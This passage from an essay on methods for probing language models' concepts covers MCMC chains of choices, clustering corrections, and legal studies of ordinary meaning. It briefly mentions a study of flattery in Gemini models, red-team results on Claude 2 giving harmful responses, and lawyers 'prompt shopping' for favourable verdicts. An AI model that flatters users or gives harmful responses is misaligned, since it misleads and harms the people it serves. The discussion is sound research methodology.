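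The last procedure gives the model a definition of the concept. In 1955 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap imagined an investigator who gives a robot a definition and a description of an individual, then asks whether the individual fits the definition. Bradley Allen's *Carnap's Robot Redux* does this with a language model. Allen offers the method to philosophers who want to improve a concept, because they can use it to compare the cases a proposed definition covers with the facts in a database such as Wikidata. He acknowledges that the method depends on trusting the model to capture meaning.

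Suppose a model is given the definition "a vehicle is a machine with an engine that carries people", which excludes skateboards. If the model classifies a skateboard as a vehicle, it may be using the word in its usual sense instead of applying the definition. A researcher can check this by replacing "vehicle" with an invented word. If the model correctly answers that a skateboard is not a vehicle, it has applied "engine" and "carries", but this is not evidence that its own concept of a vehicle requires an engine.

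### A chain of choices

In all these procedures, the researcher chooses the cases in advance. That is a problem when the category is large and she doesn't know where its edges are. Psychologists have a method that uses each answer to choose the next case. It is called Markov chain Monte Carlo, after a family of statistical techniques for sampling from complicated probability distributions. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths adapted these techniques to human participants in 2007, and Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to GPT-4 in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*.

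They wanted to know which colours the model associates with a strawberry. A colour is given by three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness, which allows for more than three million colours. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with a random colour.
2. Generate a second colour, usually one close to the first.
3. Ask the model which of the two better matches a strawberry, with the options in random order.
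4. Keep the colour it chooses and go back to step 2.

The chain drifts towards strawberry colours and then moves among them. Once it has run long enough that the starting colour no longer matters, the colours it visits are a sample from the category. They show which colour is most typical and how far the category extends.

This works only if the model chooses in a particular way, which statisticians call the Barker rule:

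P(choose the new colour) = p(new) ÷ [p(new) + p(current)]

Here p is the weight that the category gives to a colour. Suppose there are only two colours, and red has three times the weight of orange. When the chain is at orange, the model moves it to red three times in four, and when it is at red, the model moves it to orange one time in four. If the chain spends three quarters of its time at red, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, because ¾ × ¼ = ¼ × ¾, so the share of time at each colour stays constant and matches the weights. The same argument covers any number of colours, as long as the program is equally likely to propose either of any two colours from the other.

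With people, the method relies on participants choosing each option in proportion to its underlying probability. *PriorProbe* (2026), which applies the method to facial expressions, asks participants which of two faces better shows an emotion and assumes that they choose in this way. If a participant always picked the better face, the chain would move to one face and stay there.

Zhu and colleagues ran four chains of 500 steps for each of six things, including chocolate, grass and lavender, at a temperature of 1. They compared this method with three others: asking GPT-4 outright for a colour, asking it whether random colours matched, and having it fill in one missing number at a time. The last is a version of Gibbs sampling, a related technique, and it settled much faster. For four of the six things, the chain of choices came closest overall to the colours that people had chosen in an earlier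 study.

The chain came closest to the human data but was still far from it. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, its distances ran from 0.81 for lavender to 0.98 for grass. Part of this gap may come from the measurement. Each comparison spread 500 colours over 1,800 small boxes, so even two samples from the same distribution could appear some distance apart. The human data also came from a different task, in which people moved a slider and the experimenters averaged five answers at a time. GPT-4, by contrast, received colours only as lists of numbers. The study gives better evidence that a chain can recover more than a direct question does than it gives about what GPT-4's concept of a strawberry was like.

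### Chains that go wrong

A related method bases each new question on the model's previous answer. The researcher tells the model, for example, that a coin came up heads 7 times out of 10 and asks how many heads to expect in 100 tosses. If the model answers 70, a computer simulates 10 tosses of a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads, and the researcher asks again using the new result. In theory, after enough rounds the guesses show what the model expects of coins before it sees any tosses, which statisticians call its prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) used this method, which psychologists had already used to study people's concepts and categories. The guesses clustered at the two extremes, as though the model expected every coin to land heads always or never.

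Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation, in which the extremes come from the procedure and the "prior" is false. A model with no expectations would just repeat the proportion it was given. Sooner or later, 10 simulated tosses would all land the same way. If they were all heads, the model would predict 100 heads, the next 10 tosses would all be heads, and the chain would stay at all heads. A chain that began at 7 heads out of 10 would end there 70 per cent of the time.

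One test is to start the chain at different points, because a real prior should emerge from all of them. Cui and Yu did this at a temperature of 1. The results for GPT-4o mini changed with the starting point, much as the simple explanation predicts. Those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not, and its predictions clustered around half heads, a sensible expectation for a coin. But GPT-4o ended at all heads wherever it started, apparently because it tended not to predict zero heads and so could get stuck only at the other end. Cui and Yu don't think this reflects a prior that coins always land heads. So the test can identify some untrustworthy chains, but a chain that passes may still mislead.

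Researchers have since applied the method to models several generations newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B make chains of choices between pictures. For each choice, an image generator with ten adjustable features produced two versions of a picture that differed in one feature, and the model chose the one that better matched a word such as "sittable", "cheap" or "intelligent". Each model completed ten chains of 2,000 choices for each of 23 words.

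Some chains had not settled by the end. A common check compares chains that started in different places, and gives a value near 1 if they have reached the same distribution. Researchers usually want 1.1 or less. The typical value for Claude and GPT-5.4 was between 1.02 and 1.20, depending on the kind of picture, but for Gemini and Qwen it reached about 1.6 on words about art. There, both models accepted only 7 or 8 per cent of the proposed changes, so their chains hardly moved. In Gemini's chains about art, the correlation between successive states was 0.88. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 100 states carry about as much information as six independent ones.

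Cherep and colleagues also asked the models to rate single pictures and to compare pictures from a fixed set. These simpler methods produced flatter profiles than the chains did, with less difference between features. The chains may have found combinations of features that the simpler methods did not reveal, but Cherep and colleagues note that a sharper profile can also be wrong.

Their results also show that such a method is far from isolating a concept. The feature that the chains linked most strongly to "intelligent" was eyeglasses, which reflects a stereotype and is not part of being intelligent. A chain recovers everything that makes a picture seem to fit a word, whether or not it belongs to the concept. The result is also a summary of the model's behaviour, and the model need not store any such summary. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models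 By Inferring Prior Distributions*, say this explicitly of their own method, which estimates a prior from token probabilities without running a chain.

### Why 900 answers can be worth 34

In an invented example, a researcher writes nine versions of the skateboard question and collects 100 answers to each. Overall, 60 per cent of the answers are yes, but the rate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so one wording might produce 35 per cent and another 85. If all 900 answers were independent, the standard error of the overall rate would be √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 900), or about 1.6 percentage points, and she could report 60 per cent, give or take about 3 points.

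The answers are not independent in the way she needs, because each wording pushes all its answers in the same direction. After 20 answers to a question that produces 85 per cent yeses, 80 more mostly confirm what she already knows about that question. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview 100 people in each of nine villages instead of 900 people from all over the country. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard correction:

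effective number of answers = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

In this formula n is the total number of answers, m is the number per wording, and r is the share of all the variation that comes from differences between wordings. The part in square brackets is the design effect. For yes-or-no answers, the total variance is the rate of yeses times the rate of noes:

r = 0.25² ÷ (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.0625 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.2604

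effective number = 900 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2604) ≈ 33.6

standard error = √(0.24 ÷ 33.6) ≈ 0.085

The 900 answers carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, so the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 17. Even that margin is too small, because nine wordings are too few to measure the variation between wordings well. A standard correction for the small number of wordings widens the range to roughly 40 to 80 per cent.

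Collecting more answers to the same nine questions would hardly help. With 10,000 answers to each, the effective number would rise only from 34 to 35. Spreading the same 900 answers over more wordings helps a great deal, if the new wordings vary as much as the old ones:

| Wordings | Answers to each | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 34 | 0.085 |
| 30 | 30 | 105 | 0.048 |
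| 100 | 9 | 292 | 0.029 |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 0.016 |

Real studies show clustering of a similar strength. *Who Gets Named* (2026) ran each of 120 prompts five times on each of four models. Its r was 0.258, almost the same as in the invented example, but less information was lost because each prompt had only 20 answers. The 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, first analysed 8,830 responses as if they were independent. They were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses, so the published margins of error were less than half as wide as they should have been.

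Correcting for clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. The main results of *The Granularity Gap* held after the correction. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that its large effects held after a similar correction, but several small ones did not. A researcher can probably ignore clustering when testing whether a model usually calls a car a vehicle, but it may change the answer when testing whether the model accepts bicycles slightly more often than skateboards.

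### A sample of what?

The figure of 34 applies if the researcher wants to estimate how often the model would say yes across all the wordings she might have used. If she cares only about her nine questions as written, differences between them no longer make her estimate uncertain, and the standard error is about 0.014. If she can also read the probabilities directly, the standard error is zero. She would then know exactly how often this model says yes to those nine questions, but she probably wanted to learn something more general.

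Researchers can also confuse the rate of prompts that can cause trouble with the rate of troublesome responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a report by Anthropic on its model Claude 2, which gave a harmful response in four of 328 test cases. In one of the four, only about half of the sampled responses were disrupted. Four in 328 is therefore a rate of prompts, and the rate of troublesome responses, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from it.

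Generalising from the nine wordings to all possible ones assumes that the nine are roughly a random sample, but researchers usually write variants by editing one original. All nine versions in the insurance study share the phrase about ordinary speakers of English. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every answer to them as a single unit. By that standard, the nine versions of the skateboard question are one observation. This is too strict for a claim only about skateboards, but right for a claim about how the model applies "vehicle" to things in general. To support the general claim, she needs to ask about more things as well as use more wordings.

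For a conclusion about language models in general, one model is a sample of one, however many answers it gives. Testing 15 models helps, but they provide less evidence than 15 independent models would, because many of them learned from much the same text and some come from the same company. *GYROval* (2026) notes that standard corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters, where each model is a cluster. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time gives one 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

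The researcher has not sampled any English speakers. The model's answers tell us about speakers only if we assume that the model resembles them, and no amount of sampling from the model can test that assumption. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to measure the resemblance. It compares simulated answers with real ones to estimate how many human respondents the model can stand in for, and the worse the match, the smaller the estimate. The method requires human data on similar questions.

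### Designing a study

Being able to collect many answers quickly also makes it easy to find whatever result one is looking for. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring, and the finding would have looked robust.

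As a remedy, Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. For studies of models, she would have them include the full text of every prompt, the rule for handling refusals, and the number of prompts they tried beforehand. Some trial and error is unavoidable, but researchers can do it without testing the hypothesis. Aher and colleagues revised their prompts until the model nearly always gave a valid answer, and only then looked at what the answers were.

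A study of "vehicle" could test the hypothesis that the model applies the word to things that can carry someone against the rival hypothesis of repetition. The researcher can again use invented objects, but this time she writes two descriptions of each of 30 objects. The two are identical except that the object can carry a person in one and is too weak to in the other. The first hypothesis predicts more yes answers for the sturdy versions, while repetition predicts little difference.

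She then writes many wordings of the question and uses each one for both versions of an object. A wording that makes the model more likely to say yes should raise both yes rates, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about comparing models. When every model answers the same prompts, clustering by prompt makes the comparison more precise, so it would be a mistake to widen the margin of error with the design effect. This helps research on concepts, because a conceptual distinction appears as a difference between cases, and the overall yes rate matters much less.

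The study also needs control questions whose answers are not in doubt. If the model says that a bookshelf is a vehicle 40 per cent of the time under some wording, its answers about the invented objects under that wording are weak evidence. Models can also favour some answers when the question gives no reason to. Cheng and colleagues showed three small models random strings of letters and asked how far someone had shifted each letter along the alphabet to produce them. All 26 possible answers were equally good, yet each model clearly favoured some, and the preferences differed between models. Another useful control is to change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the object's colour. If changing the colour affects the answers as much as changing whether the object can carry someone, the result counts against the hypothesis.

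She should run the study on several models from different developers and report each one separately, since an average could hide the fact that half of them showed no effect. She should also record the exact version of each model, the date, the temperature and any standing instructions. A company can change a model without changing its name, and Ong points out that an update may make earlier results obsolete. If someone repeats the study and gets a different answer, the record will at least show whether they tested the same model.

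## Do sampled answers match what human speakers say?

Whether a model's answers match those of human speakers matters outside philosophy too, because American courts often decide cases based on what a word means to ordinary speakers.

### A judge asks about landscaping

The trampoline dispute in the last section comes from a real case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), about the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance policy. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, wrote a separate opinion and asked language models, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" He argued that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, so they can offer "useful statistical predictions" about how ordinary people use words. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) quotes him as saying that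 he had first thought the idea "positively ludicrous" but was now "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

In *United States v. Deleon*, later that year, the court had to decide whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" that person. Newsom consulted models again but claimed less for them. He now thought they might play a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other tools in helping judges work out the ordinary meaning. This claim is easier to defend, because a fallible model can still help if its errors differ from those of the dictionary and the judge.

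Judges need some check on their own sense of the language. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, give an example from a 2023 Supreme Court case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children on an overnight trip to an amusement park. Barrett thought it was common sense that this went beyond the instruction, but when Tobia and two colleagues asked people, 92 per cent said the trip did not violate it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that a poll of 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle questions of meaning. Such polls take time and money, so a model that reliably gave the same answers would be valuable.

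Newsom's argument has a gap, however, because a model that has learned from how people use "landscaping" may still be unable to report on that use. Purushothama and colleagues think it more likely that a model asked about a word imitates or summarises what people have written about words in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums. People's accounts of their own speech can be wrong, as Labov found in Philadelphia. And if the model mostly repeats dictionaries, it adds little for a judge who has already consulted one, which weakens both Newsom's modest claim and his ambitious one. A summary of what people say about words might still predict survey answers well, but the only way to find out is to compare the model's answers with survey answers.

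### A hundred answers about each vehicle

Engel and McAdams compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about "vehicle" with human answers, using Tobia's survey as the benchmark. That model is now several generations out of date, so the figures are little evidence about current models, but anyone who repeats the study with a newer one will face the same methodological problems.

They didn't use GPT-4, which was already available, because they feared that a more accurate model would give only the most popular answer. If 51 per cent of speakers count a bicycle as a vehicle and 49 per cent don't, a court needs to know that opinion is almost evenly split. They asked the model about each of 25 objects 100 times, at a temperature of 1, and tried four prompts.

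The first prompt was Tobia's own question, "Is the following a vehicle?" GPT answered yes every time for 11 objects and no every time for three. People agreed much less, and only the truck got a yes from more than 95 per cent of them. GPT also usually answered yes for a drone, though only 19 per cent of people did, perhaps because of the same military phrase that Sytsma found in the American corpus.

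The second prompt asked GPT to define a vehicle before classifying the object. Its definitions were sensible, roughly a machine for transporting people or goods, but its answers became even more uniform, with 12 objects getting a yes every time. The third prompt told GPT that 2,835 people had answered Tobia's question and asked what percentage had said yes. Its guesses for the same object ranged from 0 to 100, so the averages for almost all the objects were near the middle.

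The fourth prompt also asked how many people had said yes, but GPT had to choose one of seven phrases, ranging from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all". This worked much better. GPT's average answers followed the survey closely for things that most people call vehicles, but it still overestimated how many people had said yes for the rest.

Engel and McAdams tested the match with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how often two sets of figures would differ at least this much if they came from the same distribution. The probabilities were 0.0054, 0.0018 and 0.0019 for the first three prompts and 0.28 for the fourth. They concluded that with the right prompt GPT provides data equivalent to that from a large survey, although they acknowledged that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

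The test is also poorly suited to the question because it compares the overall spread of two sets of figures and ignores which object each figure belongs to. If GPT had swapped its figures for crutches and trucks, the result would have been the same. The chart that shows the objects one by one is better evidence for the fourth prompt.

A more serious problem is that Engel and McAdams tried four prompts and kept the one that agreed with the answers they already had. One of the four was bound to come closest. A fair test would use the same prompt, unchanged, on another word that people have been surveyed about.

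The benchmark also probably rests on only 73 people's judgments of each object, although Engel and McAdams describe the percentages as coming from 2,835 people. No whole number of people out of 2,835 gives the reported 97.26 per cent for the truck, whereas 71 out of 73 does, and the other 24 percentages are all whole numbers of 73rds too. The larger number probably covers the whole of Tobia's survey. With 73 people, a figure near the middle has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the bicycle could be anywhere from 56 to 78 per cent.

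Engel and McAdams then used the fourth prompt to ask questions that nobody had put to people. For example, they told GPT that a park had banned vehicles and gave one of six reasons for the ban. When the reason was to prevent accidents, GPT became slightly more likely to count crutches and pogo sticks as vehicles and slightly less likely to count cars and trucks, which is odd because cars and trucks are more dangerous. The differences were small, and Engel and McAdams inferred that the purpose of the rule would make little difference to the general public either. But this may be true only of GPT-3.5, and a survey would be needed to find out.

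### Nine wordings of an insurance dispute

Purushothama and colleagues set a harder test, using 138 insurance scenarios from a study by Brandon Waldon and others. In that study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States judged whether a policy covered a loss, with about 30 judgments per scenario. In one scenario, Steve's policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages his car's GPS navigator. The majority said "covered" in 84 scenarios and "not covered" in 54, so a program that always answered "covered" would agree with the majority 61 per cent of the time.

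Some of the 15 models did little better than a program that always gives the same answer, and Purushothama and colleagues compare them to a stopped clock. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same verdict in all 138 scenarios, and three more did so in at least 127.

The other models changed their verdicts with the wording. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of the study's 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This figure slightly understates the models' consistency, since one confusing double negative is enough to break unanimity. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 scenarios, about half. Without the four most troublesome wordings, it was consistent in 92 scenarios, or two thirds. In the remaining third, its verdict depended on choices such as whether the question ended in "yes or no" or "no or yes".

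A lawyer could try different wordings until the model gives the answer that suits the client, which critics call prompt shopping. David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who favour using models to interpret contracts, reply that a method doesn't have to be perfect if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. Lawyers can also pick the dictionary that suits them best. But trying a hundred prompts takes much less effort than finding a hundred dictionaries, so courts would have to make each party disclose every prompt it tried.

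To compare the models with people, Purushothama and colleagues subtracted each model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered". They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the human percentages that a straight line based on these differences accounts for. R² ranges from 0, where the differences don't help predict the human percentages, to 1, where they predict them perfectly. The table shows the wording on which each model did best.

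| Model | Best wording | R² | Human majority predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | "yes or no" | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, post-trained | "yes or no" | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, post-trained | "yes or no" | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 70B, base | two options, "not covered" first | 0.25 | 69% |
| Llama 8B, post-trained | two options, "covered" first | 0.20 | 67% |
| OLMo 7B, post-trained | "yes or no" | 0.18 | 64% |
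| The other nine | various | 0.10 or less | 38–64% |

The last column makes the models look better than they otherwise would, because the researchers used the human answers to set each model's cutoff between "covered" and "not covered". Other wordings of the question gave a worse match. For the post-trained Llama 70B, R² fell from 0.52 to 0.26 when the researchers asked the model whether it agreed that the person was *not* covered. Another wording reversed the relationship, so that the model leaned towards "covered" where people leaned against it.

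Purushothama and colleagues call the best results moderate and conclude that the evidence "spectacularly fails to meet the burden of proof". I think this is fair for most of the models but a little harsh on GPT-4. Its R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which is high for a study of this kind. With only about 30 judgments per scenario, the human percentages are uncertain by up to 18 points, so even a perfect model of the population would have an R² below 1.

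People and models were also asked different questions. In one scenario, Belinda's policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 was nearly certain that she was covered, but only 17 per cent of people agreed. People had been asked whether the policy covered the claim, and many presumably noticed that paint is not water. The models were told to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood", and a bathtub inside the house is plainly an internal source. GPT-4 may therefore have answered the question it was given better than the comparison suggests.

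Martínez (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result. *Traditional and Computational Canons* asks whether the dictionaries and rules of interpretation that judges cite help them find the ordinary meaning or only justify a decision they prefer. Using disputes from real cases, he found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 per cent of items, and on 83 per cent of those with a clear majority. He concluded that models can track popular understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues answer that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Both can be right, because a method that does no worse than judges may be good enough for studying how people use words but not for deciding a case like Belinda's.

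The study was mainly meant to test Newsom's premise that a huge amount of text is enough, so nearly all the models had little or no post-training. The base version of Llama 70B had an R² of 0.25 at best, and post-training roughly doubled it, so pretraining alone did not produce the better match. But base models are bad at answering questions of any kind. The base model may have learned how people use "accessory" but been unable to show it in yes-or-no answers. This possibility matters for finding out what the model has learned, though not for a judge who only sees the answers.

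### What newer models have changed

In 2026 Dawson Petersen and two colleagues repeated the insurance study with GPT-5 and collected new human judgments. Purushothama and colleagues report that changes in wording affected GPT-5's answers relatively little when it reasoned before answering, but that its answers still did not match people's well. A model can therefore give the same verdict for every wording, which makes it harder to manipulate, and still be wrong about what people would say.

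Defenders of the method also question how critics measure inconsistency. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the answers varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that he reports how widely the answers spread, while a court needs to know how often the verdict flips. The distinction is sound, since two paraphrases that yield probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 for "covered" differ widely but give the same verdict. But the objection doesn't apply to the insurance study, which counted verdicts and found that they flipped often.

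Patel and colleagues tested 26 models from six companies on a vaguer word, "reasonable", which the law often uses, for instance when it requires a shop to take reasonable care of its customers. They asked for 25 quantities, such as the reasonable length of a police traffic stop, the reasonable delay to a building project, and the reasonable number of loud events per year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood. About half of their 500 human participants answered the same questions, and each model answered each question 20 times. The models' answers generally followed people's and often fell within the range that people gave, though statistical tests found differences between the two.

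Yonathan Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on moral and legal judgment. When people judge whether someone was negligent, they give more weight to social norms than to economic costs. They are more willing to say that a person who was lied to still consented if the lie was about something that mattered to her decision than if it was about the nature of what she agreed to. When they interpret contracts, they stick closely to the written terms. Models reproduced the direction of all three effects, even where legal doctrine takes a different view, which suggests that they were not just repeating legal textbooks. But the effects were often larger or smaller in models than in people. In the negligence study, for example, social norms influenced the models' judgments more than people's.

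### The missing disagreement

A survey measures how much people disagree as well as their average answer, and models are worse at reproducing the disagreement. Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers varied less than people's, and that a model sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. A speed limit of 45 miles an hour is a fixed rule, whereas a jury deciding how quickly a grocery shop should have cleaned up a spill is supposed to consider the circumstances. A model that gives the same number of minutes every time has missed the flexibility of the concept, even if the number is close to the human average.

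Patel and colleagues removed extreme values from both groups before comparing the answers. People's answers were more spread out, so this should have narrowed the gap between the groups. A few respondents with unusual answers therefore do not explain the gap.

Other studies have found that different models give similar answers. Patel and colleagues cite work by Jiang and others on open-ended questions, which found that models repeat themselves and that the similarity between models is even stronger. The likely reasons include shared training text, similar training goals and similar post-training. The similarity between models matters because 20 answers from one model might be comparable to 20 answers from one person, who would also repeat herself. The right comparison would then be between 26 models and 26 people.

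In the insurance study, post-training made the model's answers both more informative about people and more extreme. Across the 138 scenarios, the base version of Llama 70B gave "covered" a probability between 0.21 and 0.48. After post-training, the range was 0.02 to 0.85. Much of the base model's probability went to words that were neither yes nor no, so its narrow range does not mean that it had captured people's disagreement.

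GPT-4's answers were more extreme still. The line that Purushothama and colleagues fitted to its answers implies that when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", a little over 80 per cent of people agreed on average. When it put all its probability on "not covered", about 30 per cent of people still said "covered". Treating GPT-4's probabilities as survey results would therefore overstate how much people agree. Waldon and colleagues had found the same tendency in an earlier model, InstructGPT, and reduced it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The exaggeration may therefore be partly correctable if human answers are available for comparison.

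The missing opinions come more from some groups than others. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, and that they favoured the government and corporations more than people's answers did. These findings are preliminary, as the researchers say, but if they hold up, they matter a great deal for "reasonable", because legal scholars have long suspected that different groups apply the word differently. For example, Black and white Americans may disagree about what makes a police stop reasonable. An average that leans towards one group would hide the disagreement the researcher wanted to study.

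### The same figures from different concepts

Even if a future model matched every percentage in a survey, it could still sort things differently from the people surveyed, because the percentages describe a population rather than any individual thinker's concepts.

Two towns of 100 people could give the same survey results even if no one in one town sorted bicycles and wheelchairs the same way as anyone in the other. In the first town, 50 people might count both as vehicles and 50 count neither. In the second, 50 might count only bicycles and 50 only wheelchairs. A survey in either town would find that 50 per cent count bicycles as vehicles and 50 per cent count wheelchairs. A researcher could tell the towns apart by looking at each person's pair of answers. With a model, she would have to ask about both things in the same conversation, because separate runs on bicycles and wheelchairs don't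 produce pairs of answers.

The form of the question also matters. In the prompt that worked, Engel and McAdams asked GPT to predict what other people had said. A linguist can predict how teenagers will use a slang word that she would never use herself, and her accuracy is evidence about the teenagers but shows very little about how she sorts things. The direct question, "Is the following a vehicle?", comes closer to testing the model's own concept, and on that question GPT-3.5's answers differed from people's for drones, toy cars and wheelchairs.

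In an earlier survey of over 200 people, Tobia found that they place a reasonable amount between the average amount and the ideal one. If building projects usually run ten weeks late and ideally would not run late at all, people might call four weeks reasonable. A model could also say four weeks because it has often read that figure in contracts, so a single matching figure cannot show that it relates reasonable amounts to average and ideal ones. Patel and colleagues asked some of their human participants for the ideal amounts but asked the models only for the reasonable ones, so their results cannot show whether the models relate the two as people do. A stronger test would describe an invented trade, state its average and ideal delays, and check whether the delay the model calls reasonable falls between them and moves when either changes.

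### Has the model read the study?

A model may also match a survey because the survey, or a discussion of it, was in its training text. This is a particular risk with "vehicle". The philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the ban on vehicles in the park famous in 1958, and Engel and McAdams found 294 articles in a database of law journals that mentioned vehicles, parks and Hart close together. Tobia published his results in 2020, before GPT-3.5 existed.

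GPT-3.5 probably had not memorised Tobia's percentages, though. The third prompt gave it the exact question and number of participants, which should have helped it recall them, but its guesses varied widely. It might still have picked up from legal writing that bicycles are a hard case and trucks an easy one. That would improve its match with the survey but would not show how it handles words that lawyers have not spent decades arguing about.

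Waldon and colleagues published the insurance scenarios in 2023, and Purushothama and colleagues say that every model they tested except GPT-2 might have been trained on them. Such training would tend to improve the match with human answers, so it casts some doubt on GPT-4's 83 per cent but doesn't undermine their main conclusion that the match was too weak for use in court.

The danger is greatest when a study tests only the direction of a well-known effect. Individual percentages are hard to remember, but a paper's summary and later discussions of it usually state the direction. Philosophers have been writing about Knobe's chairman for more than twenty years. A model could give the usual pair of answers because it judges the story as people do or because it has learned what people say about this story, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same doubt applies to any previously published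 effect in *The Generative Reasonable Person*. A model that had only learned from reports of an effect would get its direction right but might get its size wrong, which is roughly what Arbel found. But post-training that makes answers more extreme could also produce this pattern.

Researchers can test for recall of published answers, or avoid it, in several ways. Patel and colleagues took 13 of their 25 questions from Tobia's published survey and wrote the other 12 themselves. If models match people noticeably better on the old questions than on the new ones, recall is a likely explanation. A better method is to survey people after the model's training has ended, using stories that have never appeared in print. Researchers can also change a famous story so that people no longer give the famous answer, which a model that relies on recall will still tend to give.

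### Using a model before the survey

Models can still be useful to people who study language. Engel and McAdams made 42,500 requests for their study, far more than they could have afforded to put to people. They suggest using models to narrow down what is in dispute and saving surveys for cases where the answer is both uncertain and important. *Generative Gap Filling* adds that one can measure a model's uncertainty and rely on its answers only when that uncertainty is low. Arbel suggests that a regulator could use a model to find out which of two formats makes a product warning more noticeable.

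Arbel's suggestion fits the evidence fairly well, since models have been better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. The safest use of a model's answers is to choose what to test. If a model suggests that people care more about norms than about costs, and a survey shows that they don't, the researcher has lost a little time but hasn't published a false finding about people.

Relying on the model only when it is confident is riskier, because people agreed with each other less than GPT-4's confident answers suggested. People split almost evenly on whether a wheelchair is a vehicle, which makes it one of the most interesting objects on Tobia's list, but GPT-3.5's answer was yes, with fairly high confidence. A researcher who used GPT-3.5 in a pilot study to remove the easy cases would have removed the wheelchair. She can guard against this by also asking people about some of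 the cases that seem easy.

Sampled outputs can also contain unusual examples, or objections to a reading, that a researcher or judge has not thought of. Waldon and others propose that a judge prompt a model for arguments on both sides instead of a verdict. In the trampoline case, the arguments might be that sinking a trampoline into the ground reshapes the garden, and that a landscaper's usual materials are plants, soil and stone. The judge can assess both points without relying on the model's answer about what "landscaping" means.

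## Do a model's answers fit together as the use of one concept should?

A model whose answers match people's survey answers may still lack its own concept of a vehicle. A researcher can look for this concept by comparing the model's answers with one another instead of with people's. Someone who has the concept can say roughly what a vehicle is, decide whether a skateboard is one, judge whether a skateboard is more like a bicycle or a bookshelf, and name some vehicles. According to the coherence criterion, if a single concept guides all these answers, she should also accept the vehicles she names as vehicles when asked, and most of them should fit her definition.

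How consistent a model's answers must be depends on the theory of concepts. If concepts are definitions, any case that a thinker sorts against her own definition is a mistake. A pluralist about concepts expects quick answers, which draw on a prototype, to differ sometimes from considered ones. Coherence is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers still need human answers for comparison, but only to learn how coherent a thinker with the concept usually is.

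Having a concept doesn't require agreeing with other people about what it covers. English speakers who called whales fish still had a concept of fish, and a model that counted only motorised things as vehicles in every task would have a concept that most people don't share. A model could also agree with people without having the concept. It could give the same definitions as people because its training data included dictionaries, and the same examples because the data included lists, with nothing connecting the definitions to the examples.

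### Thirty tools and reptiles

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, compared three tasks from cognitive psychology, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians. In the first task, Belgian students had listed features of each thing in Dutch, and four raters had checked which features were true of which things. In the second, 18 Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a target word. In the third, ten Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

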